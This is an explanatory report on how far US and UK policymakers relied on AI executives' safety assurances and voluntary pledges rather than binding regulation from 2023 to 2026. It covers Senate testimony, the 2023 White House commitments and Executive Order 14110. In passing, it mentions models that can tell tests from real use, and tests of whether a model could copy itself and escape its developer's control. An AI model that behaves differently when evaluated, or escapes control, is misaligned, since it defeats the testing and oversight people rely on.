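# Policymakers' Reliance on AI Executives' Assurances in Place of Binding Regulation

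## What does it mean for a policymaker to rely on an executive's assurance?

A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Since 2023 the leaders of these companies have told governments, in hearings, private meetings and signed pledges, that they test their systems and will manage the dangers. Over the same years the US federal government and the United Kingdom have leaned mostly on such pledges, and California's governor vetoed a major state bill on frontier models. Critics often say that officials passed no law because they took executives at their word.

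The claim that a policymaker relied on an executive's assurance is about causes, and it can be false even when the timing fits. The policymaker may have lacked the votes for a law, feared losing ground to China, or thought the proposed bill was bad, and then cited a pledge because one was available.

### Assurances, pledges and rules

An assurance is a statement by a company leader, in testimony, a letter, a meeting or a pledge, that the company does or will do something for safety. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports one from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said that companies would carry out internal risk reviews and that external auditors would examine the technology. A senator who votes against strict rules because an executive argued that they would let China take the lead is not relying on an assurance,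 because the executive's claim is about the rules and not about what the company does for safety.

A voluntary commitment is a published pledge that no law requires and that carries no set penalty for breaking it. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains eight. Under the first, companies promised red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the firm attack a model to find its flaws, for every major release of a model beyond the existing frontier. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that, without a penalty, a company can stay out, sign and change nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody outside can check. They also see advantages in letting firms try different ways of meeting a pledge and keep one approach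 across countries with different legal systems.

Binding regulation means rules made by a legislature or agency that a company must follow and that a public body can enforce. American federal usage is narrower. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that a federal "regulation" is a requirement that an agency issues to carry out a law passed by Congress, generally after publishing a draft and considering public comments. The broader sense also includes statutes such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require developers to report to regulators on their internal use of AI, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding", which in these terms makes it a voluntary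 commitment.

The same accord is an example of self-regulation, in which firms set, apply and check their own rules. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main steps: each company would set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and have a committee of its own board evaluate the reports. Although the auditor is an outsider, no public body has a role in these steps.

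Forgoing regulation means rejecting, vetoing, weakening or postponing a binding rule that policymakers could realistically have adopted. Governor Gavin Newsom of California did this in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. A legislature that never had a workable proposal before it has not forgone regulation in this sense.

Reliance and regulatory capture can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers, and they identify 15 mechanisms, from campaign donations to the hiring of former officials. An official who believes a true assurance and makes a sound decision based on it has relied without any capture. A donation can stop a bill even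 if nobody involved believes what the company says. In Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture, though many disliked how much influence the industry had.

### What the companies know and governments do not

Officials ask the companies because the companies hold the evidence. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that much of this information stays undisclosed. Companies have some legitimate reasons for withholding it, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping models secure. But outsiders cannot fill the gaps by building a copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars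 to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Companies also run systems in-house that are more capable than anything they sell. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* treats this as a separate gap, since policymakers cannot assess the risks of a model they have no information about. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if officials cannot see into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any of them knew it existed. The usual public evidence is the model card, a document that the company itself writes and publishes with a model to report what the model can do and how the company tested it.

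AI companies have the expertise as well as the data. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical detail with them is like debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics far better and can always produce more of them. Interviewees in nine of the 17 interviews named "information management", in which firms choose what to share and what to withhold, as a channel of influence. They cited the details that OpenAI left out when it released GPT-4. One expert said that companies also pick out examples of their own responsible conduct to show that government has less need to step in. If assurances do change policymakers' decisions, they probably do so through this control over information.

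*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a precedent from the energy industry, where companies did not tell policymakers or the public everything they knew about how their products affected the climate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists information asymmetry, rapid innovation and concentrated resources among the conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and finds all of them in AI.

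Nobody can answer some of the questions officials have about AI systems. Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which weakens the safety testing that companies or outsiders do before release. In a hearing, "We test every model before release" sounds much like "Our models are safe," but the first describes conduct that an official with access could check. The second claims more than the executive can know, and may be wrong even if the executive is sincere. Whether an official accepted either claim is a separate question from when it is reasonable to accept it.

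The gap also doesn't prove that officials depended on companies for everything. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources. In that formal channel, at least, agencies had evidence from sources other than companies. The study does not cover private meetings and hearings, where the pattern may be different.

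### A four-step test

To rely on an assurance is to act differently because one believes it. All four of these conditions have to hold:

1. A company leader gave an identifiable assurance, with a speaker, a date and a stated action. A reputation for caring about safety is not enough.
2. The decision-maker knew of it before deciding.
3. A binding rule was a live option.
4. Without the assurance, the decision would probably have been different.

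Transcripts, letters and signatures usually settle the first two. The third depends on who is deciding. A governor with a bill on the desk plainly has a live option. A president cannot pass a statute alone but can sign an executive order or direct an agency to act, and so may have a live option even without a bill in Congress. In September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills in any Congress are not live options for anyone.

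The fourth condition is the most important and the hardest to show. Useful evidence includes the official's plans before the assurance, colleagues' written records from the time, and the official's response if the company later broke its word. A "different" decision could be a stronger or earlier rule, as well as a full law where there was none. "Probably" means more likely than not, because the record will seldom support a firmer conclusion.

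An invented case shows how the test works. A regulation requiring outside testing of every frontier model before release awaits a minister's signature. In March she writes to the prime minister that she will not sign it because a foreign investor has threatened to build its data centre elsewhere. In April the head of an AI company publishes a pledge to admit outside testers. In May the minister announces that there will be no regulation, citing the pledge as her reason.

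The first three conditions hold, since there was a pledge, she knew of it, and the regulation needed only her signature. The fourth fails because her March letter shows that she would have made the same decision in May without the pledge. She used the pledge to justify her decision but did not rely on it. If she had instead written in March that she would sign unless the companies gave outside testers access, she would have relied on the pledge, even with the same pledge and the same press statement. Someone who had only the press statement could not tell whether the minister had relied on the pledge.

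Real administrations do cite material that did not influence their decisions. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited public comments. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Ministers and governors have different audiences but a similar motive to show that they listened.

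The test handles two cases awkwardly. In the first, the minister disbelieved the pledge but could not have survived the press coverage without it. The pledge changed the outcome by giving her political cover, but she did not rely on it because she did not believe it. In the second, she trusted the company and also feared for the data centre, and either reason would have been enough. Her trust was real, but condition four fails because the fear alone would have led her to the same decision. The test will therefore miss some cases in which an assurance reinforced a choice, but it avoids counting every quoted pledge as a cause.

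### Rival explanations

Legislative gridlock is the most obvious alternative explanation for the lack of binding regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September 2026 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One bill would have required developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. If gridlock is the cause, bills should stall whether or not companies like them. But House leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and a leader who holds one back because of an executive's pledge has relied on that pledge.

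Competition with China is harder to separate from the industry's influence. Experts told Wei and colleagues that corporate representatives regularly urge policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "arms race". But governments also have their own reasons to think this way. Bengio and colleagues note that countries see AI as strategically important and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow them down, particularly if they believe rivals are not adopting similar ones.

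Officials may also fear that rules would harm innovation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for signs of capture and for the narratives used to excuse it. The most frequent narratives were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. All three concern the drawbacks of regulation, and an official could accept them all while distrusting the companies. The study describes news coverage and does not try to measure what causes capture, so it cannot establish why any official acted, but it does give a reason to doubt that trust is the default explanation.

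The next explanation is lobbying and money. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. Birhane and colleagues add political donations and a super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on elections, with tens of millions of dollars pledged to promote policies friendly to the industry. This explanation overlaps with reliance more than the others do, because lobbying meetings are one place where executives give assurances. The difference is whether the official responded to the promise or to the pressure.

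The last rival is honest doubt about a bill's design. An official can want binding rules and still reject the ones on offer. When the White House announced its pledges in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, reported a worry among some experts and smaller competitors that the rules then under discussion would favour rich incumbents able to pay for compliance. Technical objections exist too: several schemes decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training, and developers can now improve a model by spending more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not catch. Doubt can also come from the side that wants more regulation. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objects that a House draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. (Preemption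 is the displacement of state laws by federal law.)

### Main decisions, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Decision | Type |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | UK government publishes its pro-innovation framework | No new statute |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make the 2023 White House commitments | Voluntary |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join them | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Binding in part |
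| May 2024 | Companies make the Seoul commitments at an international summit | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Binding rule forgone |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds the Biden order | Binding rule withdrawn |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Binding |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Move against state rules |
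| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Binding |
| June 2026 | Two House members, one from each party, release a draft with three-year preemption | Proposal |
| September 2026 | President Trump and six company leaders sign the September 2026 accord | Voluntary |

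## What did AI executives tell the US Congress, in public and in private?

The fullest public account of an AI executive's assurances to Congress is the sworn testimony that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, six months earlier. Altman described what the company already did for safety, but he also asked the senators to regulate it and advised them to create a federal licensing agency for advanced AI. His request complicates the claim that Congress held back because it took executives at their word, since following his advice would have meant regulating.

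### Altman's testimony in May 2023

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the three witnesses which two or three rules they would adopt if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. He would set safety standards that a model had to meet before release, including a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He would also require audits by experts who worked for neither the company nor the agency.

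Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do in 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what threshold the law should use, Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure, but that he would prefer a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He also said that start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers should face lighter rules. Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, and Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry enough for China or another country to get ahead.

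Altman made most of his assurances about OpenAI's own conduct in his opening statement. He said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and put monitoring in place. He also said the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its latest model, before release. He later added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

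An official with access to the company could have checked all of those claims. During the hearing, no senator asked who the auditors were or requested their reports. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train models on artists' copyrighted work without their consent. Altman replied that creators deserved control over their work and a share of the benefits, but he did not make the promise.

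The most sceptical witness was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies. He told the senators that the large technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should. He said OpenAI had begun with a promise to work without needing a financial return, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data the company had used to train GPT-4. Yet he also told the subcommittee that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was obvious to anyone sitting next to him.

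### How the senators responded

Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the session "historic". He said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Durbin contrasted this with the early internet, when Congress gave online platforms room to grow and shielded them from many lawsuits under Section 230. He was unhappy with the result and said he did not want to repeat the mistake.

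Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new regulator. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the names of people who could run the regulator. A CNBC story carried by Newsio (2023) cited the question as a sign that the mood was warmer than at earlier hearings with technology executives, and reported that the reception worried some AI experts.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, said he was convinced that Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the risks. But Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, doubted that a new agency would be enough. He warned Altman that if the agency lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them." Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, distrusted the agency because he thought industries usually end up controlling the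 agencies that are supposed to watch them. He proposed giving people harmed by AI a federal right to sue the companies. Altman said he thought people could sue already, though he agreed that clearer laws would be good.

Senator Cory Booker expressed the most personal trust. Referring to earlier private conversations, he said he believed in Altman's values and found them compelling. He ended his questions by saying that safety would depend on enforceable "rules of the road", since most industries resist even reasonable regulation.

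The senators were warm toward Altman, and several plainly believed him, but none argued that OpenAI's own testing made a law unnecessary. Under the four-step test, Altman gave an identifiable assurance and senators heard it, but there is no sign that it turned any of them against a binding rule. If the senators relied on Altman for anything, it was for advice about what the rules should be.

### Amodei, Smith and the warning about half-measures

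Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, four days after his company and six others had made their pledges at the White House. Two prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were the other witnesses (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Amodei warned that AI could help malicious people produce biological weapons. *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that he recommended securing the AI supply chain and testing the most powerful systems, with government money to support the tests. Like Altman, he called for more government involvement.

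According to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), Blumenthal praised the White House at the hearing for recognising the need to act. He kept working on a law despite the pledges. In September he and Hawley published a framework that would require AI developers to register with an independent oversight board and would make clear that Section 230 did not protect AI products. Blumenthal said executives' testimony had helped shape it.

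On 12 September Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified to the subcommittee. He backed licensing for advanced models in high-risk uses, which put a second major company on record in favour of licences. He also argued that AI controlling critical infrastructure should have a safety brake, much as a building has a circuit breaker.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, asked Congress for more in his testimony at the same hearing. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, reports his argument that ethical principles and transparency are only "half-measures" unless backed by legal protections. A company can publish its principles and disclose how its system works and still be free to do harm. His objection applies to pledges and also to any binding law that requires only disclosure.

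Hawley said Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world" and called the result a disaster, in remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. By the autumn of 2023, senators on the subcommittee had heard both the executives' assurances and a blunt account from one of their own members of what happened when Congress left an earlier technology to the companies.

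### Dinners, meetings and closed forums

Altman began talking privately with members of Congress before he testified in public. News Sniffer's *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, a copy of a New York Times article, describes a dinner that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted for 60 House members at the Capitol. Altman spent two and a half hours demonstrating ChatGPT and answering questions, and had it draft a bill to name a post office after Lieu. The dinner was the evening before the hearing, and an anonymous guest quoted by KTVZ said the members were "riveted". Earlier that month, Altman had also discussed ideas for regulation and concerns about China's AI work with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

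The public knows that these conversations happened, roughly who was there and some of the topics, but not whether Altman made any promise about safety beyond his testimony. The same is true of the private talks that Blumenthal and Booker mentioned at the hearing.

Johnson's role grew more important when he became Speaker of the House. He met Altman at the Capitol to discuss Congress's role in AI legislation. According to the Observer-Reporter, Johnson told reporters afterwards that they agreed the technology had dangers and that Congress had a part to play, but Altman would not go into specifics. A promise made in such a meeting could affect a bill without a public record. This possibility is not evidence that Altman made one, but it is a reason to be cautious in judging how much policymakers relied on executives' assurances.

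Schumer's AI Insight Forums were the largest private channel. Fortune (2023) counted nine sessions and 165 guests between September and December. At the first, on 13 September, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and others met more than 60 senators in a closed room. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) counts 22 guests that day, about 60% of them well-known figures from technology companies. Senators could listen but not ask questions.

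Much of what is known about that session comes from Schumer. He said that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Axios (2023) also reported him as saying that some companies had taken voluntary steps to develop AI responsibly but others would not, so it was "100 percent clear" that government would have to do more. In prepared remarks that his company released, Zuckerberg argued that American companies working with the government should set the standard. Guests disagreed about whether Congress needed a new agency or could use existing bodies.

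According to Miller, nobody at the first forum proposed or promised any voluntary commitments. Unless someone gave an assurance in private, the forum therefore fails the first condition of the test of reliance, which requires an identifiable assurance. Schumer's comments are also evidence against the idea that company promises had satisfied him. He said he was moving carefully because the European Union had gone too fast and haste could "ruin things".

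Later sessions had a broader mix of guests and are better documented publicly, because some guests published written statements or spoke to reporters. At the eighth forum, in December, Schumer asked each participant to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Russell, who was there, told Miller that several people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. This is one critic's recollection, without the names of their companies. But if it is accurate, some people from the industry gave senators far more reassurance in private than Altman had given in public.

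Two senators led the objections to holding the forums behind closed doors. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and complained that senators had to sit in silence. She told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that the Senate could already hear from executives at hearings, where witnesses may have to swear an oath and senators can ask hard questions. Hawley did not attend. He said the companies had also offered to show Congress how to regulate social media in whatever way benefited them most, and he told Communications Daily (2023) that "tech moguls" should not dictate legislation. VentureBeat reported that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had already written to Schumer in June to protest against closed briefings.

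Other senators defended the contact. Bernie Sanders saw nothing wrong with a dialogue. Ted Cruz said Congress should hear from everyone and its members could make up their own minds. Mike Rounds, one of Schumer's co-hosts, pointed out that the guests also included labour leaders, civil rights activists and academics, who disagreed with one another. Blumenthal said he would learn from any source willing to help and that he had met Smith before the September hearing.

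The critics and the defenders mostly argued about who should help write the rules. Warren and Hawley feared that executives would steer Congress towards a law that protected their own companies, which is a concern about regulatory capture rather than about reliance on executives' assurances.

### From licences to funded testing

When Altman recommended licences to the Senate, OpenAI had already been lobbying over the EU's AI Act. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed officials to soften the bill, citing documents it obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. In 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not in themselves count as "high risk", a category that brings legal duties such as transparency and human oversight.

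The two positions are logically compatible, since Altman told Hirono that even the models of 2023 did not need licences, and GPT-3 was weaker than those. But when lawmakers in Brussels were considering a draft law, OpenAI asked for lighter duties on its own products. TIME reported this after the May Senate hearing and almost three months before Schumer's first forum.

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. This time he opposed requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models. According to Fortune (2025), the hearing was about beating China, and the senators were largely friendly and deferential. Altman stressed there that America's AI work must not be "slowed down" by badly designed rules (Fortune, 2025).

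In June 2026 Altman presented a more detailed version of that position in Washington. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal sign-off before a public launch. He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing, and the government to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test new models for up to 30 days before full release. The Miami Herald quoted Altman as writing that the order "gets the balance right", and noted a report that OpenAI was among the companies that had worked on the order with the White House. Altman was due to meet Johnson again on the same visit.

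In 2026, Altman still wanted people outside the company to test its models, but he had dropped his 2023 proposal to bar the sale of models that failed. Under his new plan, the company could release a model even if government scientists found a serious danger in it.

Altman may have changed his mind about which rules would work. In 2023 he had raised the risk of falling behind China, and competition had since become a larger concern in Washington. There is also a sound argument for building expertise first, because an agency without skilled testers would be licensing models it did not understand, which is close to what Blumenthal had warned about.

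This explanation is hard to reconcile with Altman's original reason for licences, which was that the country would need them as systems became much more powerful. Systems had reached that point by June 2026, so by his own reasoning the case for licensing should have been stronger. Competition with China could outweigh that case, but he knew about that risk in 2023 and recommended licences anyway.

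The other explanation is that OpenAI risked little by supporting strict regulation while it was still distant. In May 2023 no licensing bill was close to a vote in Congress. When rules came nearer, as they did in Europe, the company asked for weaker ones. But Semafor reported that spring that experts and congressional staff thought AI legislation could pass within six months to a year, and by September, according to Communications Daily, licensing was gaining momentum in the Senate. An executive who wanted only to appear cooperative would therefore have taken some risk by recommending an agency with the power to shut his company down.

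The second explanation fits the order of events somewhat better, because OpenAI was seeking lighter duties in Brussels before Altman proposed heavier ones in Washington. This conclusion is tentative without internal company documents from 2023, which could show which explanation is right. The second explanation also doesn't require Altman to have been lying, since a person can sincerely favour regulation in general and still object to each version that comes close to passing. At the end of the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said that many industries tell senators they support rules and then turn out to dislike every particular rule. He added that he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness in the witnesses.

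## Did company pledges lead the White House to put off binding rules in 2023?

While senators questioned AI executives in 2023, the White House was negotiating with their companies, and on 21 July seven of them made eight safety pledges. Just over three months later, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The pledges therefore did not take the place of binding rules, which officials had said from the start would follow. It is harder to tell whether the order would have required more if the companies had promised nothing.

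### From the May meeting to the July announcement

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met four chief executives: Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden joined briefly. He said he hoped the executives could "educate us" on what would best protect society, according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*.

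The official readout of the meeting from the White House (2023) lists only one commitment from the executives, which was to keep talking to the administration. In a statement after the meeting, Harris said the administration would advance potential new regulations and support new legislation, CFO Dive reported. She said this more than two months before the companies made their pledges.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described the negotiation in a June interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for officials and AI experts. By his account, the idea came from the government, with Biden and Harris inviting the executives in May 2023 to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. Officials then worked on the commitments with the companies, which came back with pledges in July. Buchanan did not say what officials had asked for and failed to get.

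The administration also consulted 20 other governments. The Blaze, citing NBC News, reports that former president Barack Obama helped lay the groundwork for companies to sign up.

Of the four chief executives who had come to the White House in May, only Amodei attended the announcement on 21 July. The American Presidency Project's guest list (2023) shows that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta sent other executives. Amazon sent the head of its cloud business, and Inflection, a start-up, sent its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. In his speech of about six minutes, published as *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), Biden calls the commitments "real" and "concrete", then adds that managing the risk of AI will take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight".

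### What the companies promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, the companies pledged to:

1. red-team new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or an ability to copy themselves;
2. share information about risks and safeguards with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that hold everything a model has learned, from hackers and disloyal staff;
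4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on each major new model, covering its abilities, limits, safety tests and effects on society;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

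Some of the pledges were specific enough for an outsider to check, such as those to publish a report or offer a reward. The last two of the eight pledges were so broad that almost any large AI company could claim to be keeping them. The newsletter article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the companies might already have been following most of the eight.

Where the pledges mentioned particular models, they also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the White House cited GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of existing models. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable in itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledges would apply only to the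 next generation of models.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The July wording would have covered few of their models, since most of them were not competing to build the most powerful one. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore covers models more powerful than the signatory's current best instead. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

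The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but no one was responsible for deciding when that had happened.

No one had the job of checking compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking a pledge. The companies had promised reports about their models but not about their compliance. Wang and colleagues, who later found a mixed record of compliance, call the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. In December 2024, 17 months after Amazon signed, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, emailed the company's press office to ask what progress it had made. An Amazon manager apologised and said the company was still waiting for information because of staff absences.

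When asked about enforcement on the day of the announcement, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to use "every lever" the federal government has, but added, "At the same time, we do need legislation" (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, 2023). Officials could give one example of the promised outside testing, a hacking convention in Las Vegas the following month where some of the companies would let people attack their systems.

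### Reactions to the pledges

Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in detail that the pledges mattered. *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) starts with the Federal Trade Commission's existing power to act against companies that deceive consumers. Testing and reporting would produce documents the commission could use as evidence.

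Second, she argued that a law forcing AI companies to open their data and models could be challenged under the First Amendment and spend years in litigation, while voluntary disclosure would give companies nothing to challenge. Judges had already struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. Third, she expected safety research to move faster if rival firms shared what they knew about common dangers, and four of the seven had already formed an industry forum to support such research.

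Nonnecke admitted that companies had financial reasons to write flattering reports about themselves. That weakens her first argument, because the commission would be relying on documents the companies had prepared. Her point about the courts is better, although it applies to public disclosure and not to the private reports to the government that Biden later required.

Policy analysts Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar also welcomed the pledges. In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023), they argue that governments can write and revise voluntary arrangements much faster than laws.

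James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigned for AI regulation, told O'Brien and Miller that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". Bruce Reed, who oversaw AI policy as Biden's deputy chief of staff and attended the May meeting, has since become head of AI at Common Sense Media, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*.

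In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, annotated the announcement almost line by line. Paul Scharre called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, but he also saw a "gaping hole" in them. The companies had agreed to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks, which left them free to publish the weights. Anyone who has the weights can strip out a model's safeguards. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that week, and an uncensored version appeared online within a day.

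Scharre's colleague Tim Fist thought it meaningful that the seven signatories included most of the companies able to build a frontier model. But he wanted a way for them to prove that they had done enough, particularly on security, where a company can nominally follow a procedure and still be vulnerable to theft.

In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023), David Morar and Prem Trivedi of New America, another think tank, ask for deadlines, independent audits and a formal role for civil society. They also insist that even much better pledges would be no substitute for legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, agreed and said the administration did too, writing in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that "we both agree that voluntary commitments are not enough".

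It was right about that. Biden, Zients and the critics all said in the same week that the country needed laws, but the critics doubted whether they would be passed.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its main binding provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Department was to make developers of the most powerful models report their plans for training them and keeping the work secure, who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they had.

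The reporting rule applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That was probably more than any developer had used by then, so the rule, like the July pledges, was aimed at future models. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

The order did not require a licence or let officials block a release. Buchanan said in 2024 that it "doesn't limit what they can develop". The sixth pledge had committed companies to publishing reports whose contents they chose, whereas the order required them to give the government much more detailed test results before release, in answer to the Commerce Department's questions. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the department, was to write the testing guidance on which those questions would be based.

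Much of the order covered issues unrelated to frontier models. For example, it addressed discrimination by algorithms in health care and required large federal agencies to appoint AI officers.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody revoked the pledges. The companies had presented them as a stopgap until regulation arrived, yet they outlasted the only federal rule that had made frontier developers report their safety tests. Trump could cancel the executive order without the vote in Congress that repealing a statute would have required.

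### Did the White House rely on the pledges?

The first two conditions of the four-step test are easy to meet. The companies gave identifiable assurances, with a date and stated actions, and the White House knew of them because it had helped write them.

The White House could have replaced some of the pledges with binding rules, but not all of them. Biden could require companies to report their tests to the government, and he did so in the October order. But Buchanan said the executive branch had no authority to make companies mark AI-generated content, tell the public about their training data, or make their AI systems more secure. On those subjects, the White House had no rule of its own to put off and could get only promises unless Congress acted.

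The claim that the pledges delayed regulation fails the fourth condition, that officials would probably have acted differently without the assurance. In the July text, the administration called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in the accompanying fact sheet it announced that it was already preparing an executive order. When the second group of companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". An administration that planned to do nothing might have made the same statements, but this one issued the order seven weeks after the second group signed.

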